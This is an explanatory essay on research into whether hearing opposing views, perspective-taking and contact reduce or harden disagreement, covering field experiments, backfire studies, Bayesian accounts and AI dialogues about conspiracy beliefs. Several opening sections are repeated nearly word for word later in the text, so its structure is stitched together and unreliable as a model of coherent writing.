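# Whether Exposure to Opposing Views, and Taking Their Perspective, Reduces or Hardens Disagreement

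## What counts as less disagreement, and how is it measured?

Social psychologists and political scientists study what happens to a disagreement when people on one side hear from the other. American researchers began this work in the 1930s and 1940s by studying relations between black and white people, and later researchers extended it to religion, caste, immigration and party politics. Everyday advice mostly assumes that hearing from the other side helps. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley asked 336 people whether trying to take another person's perspective would make someone better at reading that person, and about two thirds expected that it would.

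Two American field experiments tested what would ordinarily be called "hearing the other side", but one seems to have hardened people's views and the other to have softened them. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) paid Twitter users to follow, for a month, an automated account that reposted messages from the opposing political camp. Republicans who followed it became more conservative, and Democrats hardly changed. Broockman and Kalla (2016) sent canvassers door to door in Miami to talk with voters for about ten minutes about transgender people. Three months later, those voters were still more accepting of transgender people than a comparison group.

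Differences in what the researchers measured explain part of the puzzle. Bail and colleagues asked how far participants agreed with ten statements about policy, while Broockman and Kalla asked mainly how participants felt about a group of people. Someone can become firmer in their policy views while feeling more kindly toward a group. But this doesn't explain the whole puzzle, because Broockman and Kalla also found more support for a law against discrimination, which is a policy position.

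### Four outcomes that can part ways

Issue polarization is the distance between two sides' positions on a question. Researchers measure it by asking people to place themselves on a scale, and the sides converge when the distance shrinks. Persuasion doesn't always produce convergence, because both sides can move ten points in the same direction and remain equally far apart.

Affective polarization, or partisan animosity, is dislike and distrust of the other side's members, regardless of how far apart the two sides are on issues. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Some use only the rating of the other side. Others subtract that rating from the one people give their own side, so measured polarization can fall because people have cooled toward their own party, even if they feel no warmer toward the other.

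Understanding here means accuracy, or how well one side's beliefs about the other side's opinions match the opinions that side holds. According to Eyal and colleagues, very few perspective-taking experiments measure it. People tend to assume that others think as they do, and telling them to imagine another point of view weakens that habit. Eyal and colleagues warn against treating this change as a gain in accuracy, since it doesn't necessarily add any insight. In one study they cite, married people would have predicted each other's preferences better had they projected their own. The reverse problem arises with political opponents. If a researcher asks only about issues on which Republicans and Democrats are known to differ, people can do well by guessing the opposite of their own view, without having learned anything. A fair test has to include questions on which the two sides agree.

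It also matters whether an effect lasts. Many researchers have measured outcomes within minutes of the treatment, when participants still remember what the experimenter seemed to want. Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, reviewed hundreds of studies of contact between groups and found only 27 randomized experiments that followed people for at least a day. Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025), in *Why Depolarization is Hard*, pooled 77 treatments from 25 published studies of partisan animosity and found an average effect of 5.4 points on the thermometer's 101-point scale. The effect was gone within two weeks.

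These outcomes can diverge, as an invented example shows. A town is arguing over whether to close its main street to cars. Most residents want the closure, most shopkeepers oppose it, and the two groups spend an evening together in the town hall.

| | Before | The day after | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sides' average support for closure (0–100 scale) | 60 | 66 | 66 |
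| Average warmth toward the other side (0–100) | 35 | 50 | 38 |
| Average error in guessing the other side's position (points) | 20 | 8 | 9 |

The residents learned that the shopkeepers were worried about deliveries, and the shopkeepers learned that the residents were worried about their children's lungs. Each side also heard its own best arguments spoken aloud and went home slightly firmer in its position. Whether the evening reduced disagreement depends on what is measured. A councillor hoping for a compromise would say it made things worse. One who feared broken windows would have been delighted the next morning, but less so by the second month, when most of the warmth between the two sides had gone. The gain in understanding lasted, although neither councillor was looking for it. The opposite could also happen. A good traffic survey might narrow the gap to 45 but leave each side convinced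 that the other had been lying about the traffic.

### Exposure, perspective-taking and perspective-getting

The treatments in the two experiments differed as much as the outcomes. Exposure means showing people the other side's messages or arguments and asking them only to read or watch. The Twitter experiment was close to pure exposure, except that the researchers used weekly quiz questions to check who was reading.

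Perspective-taking means imagining how a matter looks to someone else. In Miami, canvassers used a technique that campaigners call deep canvassing. At the door, they asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and then to use that memory to understand a transgender person's life. Broockman and Kalla call this analogic perspective-taking, since the voter reasons from their own experience to somebody else's.

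Perspective-getting means learning how a matter looks to someone else by hearing that person's own account, while perspective-taking means imagining it. People often blur the two in everyday talk. Someone who imagines an opponent's view can draw only on what they already believe about opponents, errors included, whereas someone who listens may learn something new. In the last of their 25 experiments, Eyal and colleagues found that conversation made people more accurate about each other and that imagining did not. Epley argues in *Be Mindwise* that taking the other side's perspective can push people in conflict further apart. Real conversations often mix the two, which makes it hard to tell which one produced the result. For this reason, Kalla and Broockman (2023) treat them as separate strategies in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, after earlier field experiments had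 combined them.

### How to read the experiments

Suppose a survey finds that people with friends in the other party dislike that party less. The friendships may have softened them, but it is just as possible that tolerant people make such friends more readily. Paluck, Green and Green point to research in which this second explanation accounted for the link between contact and unprejudiced behavior. If researchers instead assign the treatment at random, the treated and untreated groups differ at the start only by chance, so a later difference beyond what chance would produce must come from the treatment. Other events during the study, such as an election that sours everyone, affect the untreated group, called the control group, as well as the treated one.

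Experimenters use different scales, so they convert their results into standard deviations to compare them. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If it is 25 points on a thermometer, a 5-point rise is an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion divides evenly, the standard deviation is 0.5, so an effect of 0.08 standard deviations raises the share saying yes by 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04, from 50 to 54 percent. An effect of that size is too small to detect in any one person. If answers follow a bell curve, the average treated person would stand above about 53 percent of untreated people, compared with 50 percent if the treatment had no effect.

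Raw thermometer points are easier to picture, and comparing them with a familiar change helps readers judge their size. Broockman and Kalla estimate that their ten-minute doorstep conversations raised warmth toward transgender people by about 10 points. Americans' warmth toward gay men and lesbians rose by less, an average of 8.5 points, between 1998 and 2012.

Take-up causes more confusion than any of this, because many people refuse what experimenters offer them. Suppose a researcher randomly picks 200 of 400 people and offers them money to read the other party's newsletter, and 120 accept. At the end, the group that got the offer rates the other party at 47 on average, and the control group rates it at 44. The effect of the offer, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect, is therefore 3 points, averaged over everyone who received the offer, including the 80 who refused.

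The newsletter's effect on those who took it, called the complier average causal effect, can be estimated from the 3-point difference between everyone offered it and the control group. If the offer did nothing to those who declined, the 120 readers produced the whole difference, and dividing 3 by the 60 percent who accepted gives 5 points. Comparing the 120 directly with the control group would be misleading, because people who agree to read the other party's newsletter were probably friendlier to that party beforehand. If the 120 ended at 52, for example, they would be 8 points above the controls, but some of that gap would probably have existed before the first issue arrived.

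A charity planning to send the newsletter to a whole city should expect a shift of about 3 points, while the 5-point figure estimates the effect of reading it. The division can mislead if the researcher counts as readers only the 40 people who finished every issue, a fifth of those who got the offer. Dividing 3 by 0.2 gives 15 points from the same data, but assumes that the other 80 readers were unaffected by what they read. Bail and colleagues publish both kinds of estimate. For Republicans, the shift on their seven-point scale was 0.12 points for the offer and 0.19 for those who followed the account throughout.

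Broockman and Kalla avoided the problem by also sending canvassers to talk about recycling with a second randomly chosen group. They could then compare the people who came to the door in each group, so no division was necessary. Their 10-point effect is for people the canvassers reached. In a city where most people don't answer the door, the average change across all voters would be much smaller.

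### Two old expectations

The contact hypothesis holds that contact between groups can reduce prejudice. The psychologist Gordon Allport set it out in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), drawing on studies of desegregated housing and workplaces. He wrote that prejudice may fall through "equal status contact between majority and minority groups in the pursuit of common goals", and more so when law, custom or the local atmosphere supports the contact. He did not believe that every kind of contact would reduce prejudice. Later writers turned this into four conditions: equal status within the situation, common goals, cooperation between the groups, and the support of authorities.

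In 2006, Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled 515 studies and found that contact was associated with less prejudice, by 0.43 standard deviations on average, whether or not Allport's conditions held. Only about 5 percent of those studies were experiments, however. The 27 experiments that Paluck, Green and Green collected gave a similar average, 0.39, but the less precise studies had larger effects, as one would expect if researchers had not published disappointing results.

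To find results that might have gone unpublished, Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, searched public registries where researchers record an experiment and its main outcomes before analyzing the data. He traced the results of 41 such experiments with almost 40,000 participants. Contact reduced prejudice by 0.08 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the older estimates. Face-to-face programs that met all four of Allport's conditions did no better. He estimates that about a quarter of future programs would do harm.

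Lowe also found that the goodwill tends not to extend beyond the people one has met. He describes an experiment in which Salma Mousa assigned Iraqi Christians to football teams that were either all Christian or included Muslims. Six months after the program, players from the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims, but they were not detectably more likely to attend a mixed social event or visit a restaurant in Muslim-majority Mosul. This seems to me the most serious problem for anyone who hopes that a few good meetings will improve relations between two large groups.

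## What counts as less disagreement, and how is it measured?

Social psychologists and political scientists study how disagreements change when people hear from the other side. American researchers began in the 1930s and 1940s by studying relations between black and white people, and later work extended to religion, caste, immigration and party politics. Everyday advice mostly assumes that hearing the other side helps. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley asked 336 people whether trying to adopt another person's perspective would make someone better at reading that person, and about two thirds said it would.

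Two American field experiments on what could ordinarily be called "hearing the other side" seem to have had different results, one hardening views and the other softening them. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, paid Twitter users to follow an automated account that reposted messages from the opposing political camp for a month. Republicans who did so became more conservative, while Democrats hardly moved. Broockman and Kalla (2016) sent canvassers door to door in Miami to talk with voters about transgender people for about ten minutes. Three months later, those voters were still more accepting of transgender people than a comparison group.

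Differences in what the researchers measured explain part of the puzzle. Bail and colleagues asked how much participants agreed with ten policy statements, while Broockman and Kalla asked mainly how participants felt about a group of people. Someone can become firmer in their policy views while feeling warmer toward a group. But this doesn't explain everything, because Broockman and Kalla also found more support for a law against discrimination, which is a question of policy.

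### Four outcomes that can part ways

Issue polarization is the distance between two sides' positions on a question. Researchers measure it by asking people to place themselves on a scale, and the sides converge when the distance shrinks. People on both sides can be persuaded without converging, for example if both sides move ten points in the same direction.

Affective polarization, or partisan animosity, is dislike and distrust of the other side's members, regardless of how far apart the sides are on issues. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Some use only the rating of the other side. Others subtract that rating from the one people give their own side, but this gap can shrink because people have cooled toward their own party, even if they feel no warmer toward the other.

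Understanding here means how accurately people on one side judge the opinions of the other. Eyal and colleagues report that very few perspective-taking experiments measure this. They warn that telling people to imagine another point of view makes them less likely to assume that others think as they do, but doesn't necessarily make their judgments more accurate. In one study they cite, married people would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed their spouse shared their own. In studies of political opponents, if a researcher asks only about issues on which Republicans and Democrats are known to differ, people can do well by guessing the opposite of their own view, without having learned anything. A fair test must therefore include questions on which the two sides agree.

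Durability also matters, but many researchers have measured outcomes right after the treatment, when a passing mood is hard to tell from a changed mind. Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, reviewed hundreds of studies of contact between groups and found only 27 randomized experiments that followed people for at least a day. Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025), in *Why Depolarization is Hard*, pooled 77 treatments from 25 published studies of partisan animosity and found an average effect of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, which decayed within two weeks.

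Suppose a town is arguing over whether to close its main street to cars. Most residents want the closure, most shopkeepers oppose it, and the two groups spend an evening together in the town hall.

| | Before | The day after | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sides' average support for closure (0–100 scale) | 60 | 66 | 66 |
| Average warmth toward the other side (0–100) | 35 | 50 | 38 |
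| Average error in guessing the other side's position (points) | 20 | 8 | 9 |

The residents learned that the shopkeepers were worried about deliveries, and the shopkeepers learned that the residents were worried about their children's lungs. Each side also heard its own best arguments and went home slightly firmer in its position. A councillor hoping for a compromise would therefore say that the evening made things worse. A councillor worried about vandalism would have been pleased the next morning, when the two sides felt warmer towards each other, but less pleased by the second month, when most of that warmth had gone. The gain in understanding lasted, although neither councillor was looking for it. A good traffic survey might have the opposite effect, narrowing the gap to 45 but leaving each side convinced that the other had been lying about the traffic.

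### Exposure, perspective-taking and perspective-getting

The Miami and Twitter experiments differed as much in their treatments as in their outcomes. Exposure means showing people the other side's messages or arguments and asking them only to read or watch. The Twitter experiment was close to pure exposure, though the researchers also asked weekly quiz questions to check who was reading.

Perspective-taking means imagining how a matter looks to someone else. The Miami canvassers used a technique that campaigners call deep canvassing. They asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and then to use that memory to understand a transgender person's life. Broockman and Kalla call this analogic perspective-taking, because the voter reasons from their own experience to someone else's.

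Perspective-getting means learning how a matter looks to someone else by hearing that person's own account. In everyday talk, people tend to confuse it with perspective-taking, which means imagining the other person's view. Someone who imagines an opponent's view can draw only on what they already believe about opponents, errors included, while someone who listens may learn something new. In the last of their 25 experiments, Eyal and colleagues found that conversation made people more accurate about each other and that imagining did not. Epley argues in *Be Mindwise* that taking the other side's perspective can push people in conflict further apart. Real conversations often mix perspective-getting with perspective-taking, which makes it hard to attribute the result to either one. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, treat them as separate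 strategies, after earlier field experiments had combined them.

### How to read the experiments

Suppose a survey finds that people with friends in the other party dislike that party less. The friendships may have softened them or, just as possibly, tolerant people may make such friends more readily. Paluck, Green and Green point to research in which this kind of self-selection could explain the link between contact and unprejudiced behavior. Random assignment solves this problem. When researchers decide by lot who gets the treatment, the two groups differ at the start only by chance, so a later difference beyond what chance would produce must come from the treatment. Comparing the treated group with an untreated control group also accounts for outside events, such as an election that makes people in both groups more hostile during the study.

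Experiments use different scales, so researchers compare results by converting them into standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 25 points on a thermometer, a 5-point rise is an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, the standard deviation is 0.5, so an effect of 0.08 standard deviations raises the share saying yes by 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04, from 50 to 54 percent. An effect that small would not be noticeable in any one person. If answers follow a bell curve, the average treated person would score higher than about 53 percent of untreated people, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

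Raw thermometer points are easier to picture, and comparing them with a familiar change helps readers judge their size. Broockman and Kalla estimate that their ten-minute door-to-door conversations raised warmth toward transgender people by about 10 points. That is slightly more than the 8.5-point average rise in Americans' warmth toward gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012, though the two figures concern different groups.

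Take-up causes more confusion than any of this, because many people refuse what experimenters offer them. Suppose a researcher randomly picks 200 of 400 people and offers them money to read the other party's newsletter, and 120 accept. At the end, the 200 who got the offer rate the other party at 47 on average, and the control group rates it at 44. The effect of the offer is therefore 3 points, averaged over everyone who received it, including the 80 who refused. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect.

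We can estimate the newsletter's effect on the people who took it from the 3-point difference between everyone offered it and the control group. If the offer did nothing to those who declined, the 120 who accepted produced the whole difference, and dividing 3 by the 60 percent who accepted gives 5 points. This is the effect on those who took the treatment up, or the complier average causal effect. Comparing the 120 directly with the control group would probably overstate the effect. Say they ended at 52, which is 8 points above the controls. People who agree to read the other party's newsletter were probably friendlier to that party beforehand, so some of the 8 points were there before the first issue arrived.

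A charity planning to offer the newsletter to a whole city should expect an effect of about 3 points, while the 5-point estimate is more useful to someone who wants to know what reading it does. The division can also mislead if the researcher counts only the 40 people who finished every issue, a fifth of those who got the offer. The same data then give 3 divided by 0.2, or 15 points, because the calculation assumes that the other 80 readers were unaffected by what they read. Bail and colleagues publish both kinds of estimate. For Republicans, the shift on a seven-point scale was 0.12 points for the offer and 0.19 for those who followed the account throughout.

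Broockman and Kalla avoided the problem by having canvassers also visit a second randomly chosen group and talk to them about recycling. The researchers could then compare the people who came to the door in the two groups, without any division. Their 10-point effect is for people the canvassers reached. In a city where most people don't answer the door, the average change across all voters would be much smaller.

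### Two old expectations

The contact hypothesis holds that contact between groups can reduce prejudice. The psychologist Gordon Allport set it out in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), drawing on studies of desegregated housing and workplaces. He thought only some kinds of contact would work. Prejudice may fall, he wrote, through "equal status contact between majority and minority groups in the pursuit of common goals", and more so when law, custom or the local atmosphere supports the contact. Later writers turned this into four conditions: equal status during the contact, common goals, cooperation between the groups, and the support of authorities.

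In 2006, Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled 515 studies and found that contact was associated with less prejudice, by 0.43 standard deviations on average, even where Allport's conditions did not hold. Only about 5 percent of those studies were experiments. The 27 experiments that Paluck, Green and Green collected had a similar average effect, 0.39, but the less precise studies had larger effects, as one would expect if researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

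Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, tried to include unpublished results by searching public registries where researchers record an experiment and the main outcomes they plan to measure before analyzing the data. He traced the results of 41 such experiments with almost 40,000 participants. Contact reduced prejudice by 0.08 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the older estimates. Face-to-face programs that met all four of Allport's conditions did no better. Lowe predicts that about a quarter of future programs would have negative effects. Half of the experiments involved an hour of contact or less, so they may have been too short to test Allport's idea. But Norwegian researchers who assigned soldiers to mixed rooms for eight weeks of boot camp also found little lasting effect.

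Lowe also found that goodwill tends not to extend beyond the people one has met. In an experiment he describes, Salma Mousa placed Iraqi Christians in football teams that were either all Christian or included Muslims. Six months after the program, players from the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims, but Mousa detected no change in whether they attended a mixed social event or visited a restaurant in Mosul. For anyone hoping that a few good meetings will improve relations between two large groups, this limit may be a bigger problem than the small average effect.

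Allport's hypothesis was about prejudice and hostility, and people who come to like each other may still disagree about taxes. Bail and colleagues stretched the idea by registering a hypothesis that contact with the other party's posts would bring policy views closer together, though they acknowledged that the earlier research concerned people who met in person. Debate also fits Allport's conditions badly, since debaters usually want opposite things. In an experiment in India, Lowe put men of different castes on either the same cricket team or opposing teams. Playing together improved relations between castes, and playing against each other seems to have harmed them, though he could not estimate the harm precisely.

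The more pessimistic expectation is that contrary messages provoke resistance. On this account, people who meet a message against their own view search for objections instead of weighing it neutrally, a habit psychologists call motivated reasoning. Arguing back leaves them more committed to their view and more aware of what divides them from the other side. A shift away from the position a message argues for is called backfire. A reader who dismisses a contrary article and keeps the same opinion has resisted it, but the article has backfired only if the reader ends up further from its position than they would have been without it. Only a control group can establish that.

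Much of the early evidence for backfire came from survey experiments in which researchers corrected factual mistakes, such as the belief that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Bail and colleagues note that, by 2018, two studies had failed to reproduce those findings. But correcting a fact is narrower than arguing for a policy, so these failed replications don't settle how people respond to a strong argument against something they care about.

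## Do people hold their views more firmly after reading strong contrary arguments?

The belief that contrary arguments harden people's views comes largely from one experiment about the death penalty. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, gave 48 students the same two studies on whether capital punishment deters murder, one finding that it does and the other that it doesn't. Afterwards, both supporters and opponents of capital punishment reported holding their original positions more strongly. Lord and colleagues attributed this to biased assimilation, which means judging evidence as stronger when it supports what one already believes.

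### The death-penalty experiment

The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of capital punishment. These students read about two studies that the researchers had invented. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighboring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so a student's preference for one method could not explain the results.

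Each student first read a card with only a study's result and rated how far it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read details of the method, critics' objections and replies to those objections. They rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, wrote a short essay explaining the ratings, and again reported any change of view. They then repeated the procedure with the other study.

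Supporters of capital punishment rated the study that found a deterrent effect 3.2 points more convincing than the study that found none, while opponents rated it 2.2 points less convincing. By the end, supporters reported having moved 1.5 points toward capital punishment, and opponents 1.7 points away from it. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reprints the figures for each stage, which show when the two sides diverged.

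| Reported change in support for the death penalty | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| After the bare result that it deters murder | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| After the bare result that it does not | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| After the details and criticism of the study finding deterrence | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| After the details and criticism of the study finding none | +0.7 | −0.8 |

After reading only the results, both groups moved in the direction of the evidence. They split only after reading the details and the critics' objections, which gave them material to defend their views. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, examined this process more closely and found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and then judged them weaker.

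Lord and colleagues' measure of polarization is weak because they asked students to report their own change instead of comparing each student's views at the start and end. Someone who has just written an essay on why a study is bad may say it strengthened their view as another way of rejecting it. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and did find polarization in people's reports of how their views on capital punishment had changed. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured the difference between people's first and last answers has found it on average. A few individuals may still harden. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization happens but is infrequent. They distinguished it from a shift that can look similar, in which people who start out neutral work out a moderate position as they read.

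Guess and Coppock add a simpler objection: the 1979 experiment had no control group. Every student read both studies, so nobody can say what those students would have reported after reading something else. To check that nothing else was wrong, Guess and Coppock repeated the original procedure online with 118 people in 2014. The pattern was even stronger this time, as supporters reported moving 2.6 points toward capital punishment and opponents 3.1 points away from it. The 1979 result therefore replicates well, but it doesn't establish that the evidence pushed the two sides apart.

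### Considering the opposite

The biased ratings are real, whether or not the polarization is, and Lord went on to look for a way to reduce them. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, started from the idea that people misjudge evidence because they never consider possibilities that conflict with their beliefs. They ran two experiments, with 150 participants, on how people assess evidence about social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible and others to consider the opposite. For a study, this meant asking themselves whether they would have judged it the same way if the same method had produced the contrary result.

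Considering the opposite corrected the bias more than the appeal to fairness did. This is probably because people who judge evidence by its conclusion already believe they are being fair, so the appeal gives them nothing new to do. Asking how they would judge the evidence if the result were reversed gives them a specific task, and they may find their answer embarrassing.

The technique is also easier than imagining how an opponent thinks. People only have to imagine a different result, so mistaken beliefs about the other side don't interfere. But it addresses how people weigh evidence, and two people who both weigh a study fairly can still disagree widely if their views were far apart to begin with.

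### The backfire effect

In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published *When Corrections Fail*, a study in which people read mock news articles, some of which included a correction of a false belief. Conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction were more convinced that such weapons had been found than those who read no correction. The sample was small, however. According to *5 Things You Should Know About the "Backfire Effect"*, on the blog Graph Paper Diaries, it consisted of 130 college students, a quarter of them conservative, so only about 30 conservatives were divided between the versions of the article. Nyhan and Reifler also collected the data in 2005 and 2006, when the Iraq war was constantly in the news.

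In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter tried to produce the effect on a much larger scale. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they corrected misleading claims by politicians from both parties on 52 issues, choosing the polarized subjects where backfire seemed most likely. They found no backfire. Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections shifted beliefs toward the facts on 85 percent of issues among liberals, 96 percent among moderates and 83 percent among conservatives.

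Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, reported that in an earlier version of the work, covering 8,100 people and 36 topics, Wood and Porter found a backfire effect only on the question of Iraq's weapons, and that it disappeared when they simplified the correction's wording. An effect that appears on only one topic and with only one wording is a poor basis for a general theory of how people respond to facts.

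Some studies, however, have found a backfire effect. Guess and Coppock list one in which correcting myths about vaccines made people who were wary of vaccination less willing to vaccinate, and a later study found the same thing. They also cite experiments in which some messages on climate change moved Republicans' views in the opposite direction from the one intended.

Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to receive different amounts of evidence and arguments about policy, rather than corrections of fact. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* slightly revises the participant counts and a few estimates but does not change the conclusions.

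Guess and Coppock ran their first experiment, on gun control, in June 2016, about ten days after a gunman killed dozens of people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida. They showed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans either invented charts linking strict gun laws to fewer or more shootings, or no chart at all. The charts barely changed people's scores on an index of views about specific gun policies. On the simpler question of whether they wanted stricter gun laws, supporters of gun control who saw evidence against it changed their views most. Their support fell by about 8 percentage points, the opposite of a backfire effect, although Guess and Coppock had not registered that analysis in advance.

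In their second experiment, 1,169 participants watched videos about the minimum wage. Supporters of a higher wage who saw two videos against it preferred a minimum wage about $1.70 lower than supporters who saw one video on each side. Opponents who saw two videos in favor raised their preferred wage by about 60 cents, though this estimate is less certain.

The last experiment reused the 1979 materials on the death penalty, and 686 people read different combinations of studies finding deterrence, finding none, or finding nothing conclusive. Across all three experiments, Guess and Coppock estimated 24 effects, and 23 were in the direction of the evidence. Eleven of those were statistically significant. In the two experiments with a follow-up, the effects had shrunk after ten days or more but had not disappeared.

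Guess and Coppock acknowledge that their method can't rule out backfire in some individuals. If 90 people move toward an argument and 10 move away from it, the average can still move toward it, and no one can observe what a particular person would have thought without the treatment. They looked for hidden backfire by splitting the samples by party, by how extreme people's views were and by how much they cared about the issue. They found one case, in which people who considered gun control unimportant became slightly more supportive of it on one measure after seeing evidence against it. The result was weak and did not survive a correction for the number of tests, and theories of backfire predict the effect among people who care a great deal, not among those who care little. Guess and Coppock also concede that seeing charts from an unknown academic is very different from arguing with an opponent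 who has just insulted you, and they speculate that evidence could drive people apart in a hostile setting.

### Parallel updating

In the last experiment, Guess and Coppock asked people how sure they were, on a scale from 1 to 7, that capital punishment reduces crime. The difference between those who read two studies against deterrence and those who read two in favor was about 0.96 points among supporters of capital punishment and about 1.02 points among opponents, in the same direction for both groups. Coppock calls this parallel updating, and he makes the general case for it in *Persuasion in Parallel*, which gathers original persuasion experiments, replications and reanalyses of earlier data.

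When both sides update in parallel, arguments change their views without settling the dispute. Among participants who read one study on each side, supporters finished at 5.08 on average and opponents at 2.47, still 2.61 points apart. For the gap to close, one side has to move more than the other, or the two sides have to receive different messages.

Views on the death penalty itself moved less evenly. The same contrast between studies shifted supporters by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale and opponents by only 0.23. Opponents may have had less room to move, or many of them may object to executions on moral grounds that don't depend on murder rates. In the latter case, they can rationally accept all the evidence and keep their position.

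In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) summarize the work of Coppock and others as showing that good information has small but consistent and durable persuasive effects, provided there are no strong cues about which group the sender belongs to. Most political messages outside a laboratory carry such cues, so the finding may not apply to them.

### When reasonable people move apart

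Experiments can show whether people's views diverge, but not whether diverging is a mistake. Judging that is easier with a standard for how people should change their minds, and the usual one is Bayes' rule. Under this rule, a person's new odds on a claim are their odds before seeing the evidence multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

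Suppose two neighbors, Ruth and Omar, disagree about whether their tap water is safe. Ruth thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it is (odds of 9 to 1), and Omar thinks there is a 10 percent chance (odds of 1 to 9). The water company then publishes a study finding the water safe. Both neighbors think such a study is four times as likely to appear if the water is safe as if it isn't.

- Ruth's odds become 9 × 4 to 1, or 36 to 1, which is about 97 percent.
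- Omar's odds become 1 × 4 to 9, or 4 to 9, which is about 31 percent.

The gap between them shrinks from 80 points to about 66, although both multiplied their odds by four. If Ruth had started at 50 percent, she would have finished at 80, and the gap would have grown from 40 points to 49. So people who agree entirely about what a piece of evidence means can still end up further apart in percentage terms.

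Now suppose Omar believes that this company commissions reassuring studies mainly when it has something to hide, so he thinks the study is four times as likely if the water is unsafe. His odds that the water is safe fall from 1:9 to 1:36, or about 3 percent, while Ruth's probability still rises to 97 percent. They are now about 95 points apart after reading the same page, though both applied the rule correctly. *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how facts bear on one another, to show that two people can rationally move in opposite directions after the same evidence when they hold different background assumptions. Here the assumption is about the company's honesty. Ruth and Omar could argue about the water for years without progress, but they could find out fairly quickly how the company had behaved in other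 towns.

Distrust can push Omar away from Ruth's view only if he believes the study tends to give the wrong answer. If he merely thinks the study may be shoddy, he should still move toward her, but less than if he trusted it. Suppose he gives it an even chance of being sound, and thinks a sound study gets the right answer 80 percent of the time and an unsound one 50 percent of the time. The study would then find the water safe 65 percent of the time if it is safe and 35 percent of the time if it isn't, a ratio of about 1.9. If he is certain that the study is worthless, the ratio is 1 and he stays where he is.

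The same arithmetic applies to the students in the 1979 experiment. A student who is 90 percent sure that the death penalty deters murder, and who gives any new study an even chance of being sound, should rate a study that agrees with her as about 60 percent likely to be sound and a contrary one as about 34 percent likely. This is biased assimilation, and it is reasonable. But under these assumptions, one study multiplies her odds by 1.9 and the other divides them by 1.9, so she should still be 90 percent sure after reading both. If she also treated her low rating of the contrary study as further evidence for her original view, she would be counting that view twice.

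The rational account also has a weakness, because it can fit almost any result. Guess and Coppock note that the Bayesian model is compatible with convergence, parallel movement and even backlash, depending on how people interpret the evidence. A reaction may be reasonable under certain assumptions, but that doesn't show that the people who reacted that way held them.

### Conversations with a language model

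Readers of a printed argument get no reply to their own reasons for disagreeing. Researchers have recently addressed this by having people argue with large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested contrary arguments on conspiracy beliefs, which many psychologists thought evidence could hardly change. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them, and 2,190 people who believed one then talked with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. In the treatment group, the researchers gave the model the person's explanation and level of belief and instructed it to persuade them out of the theory. In the control group, the model discussed the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.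 The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes.

In the main study, with 774 participants, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, on a 0-to-100 scale. Over a quarter of believers in the treatment group ended below the midpoint, compared with about 2 percent in the control group. In a second study, the difference was 12.3 points. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. The effect had not detectably faded when the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months. It also held when they assumed that everyone who had dropped out, 14 percent of the sample, had returned to their old belief.

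The drop in conspiracy belief lasted two months, which is unusual given how quickly reductions in partisan animosity tend to fade. This also makes it harder to argue that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since they would have had to keep doing so for that long. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims made by the model as true and one as misleading. In the few cases where a participant named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra drug experiments, belief did not fall.

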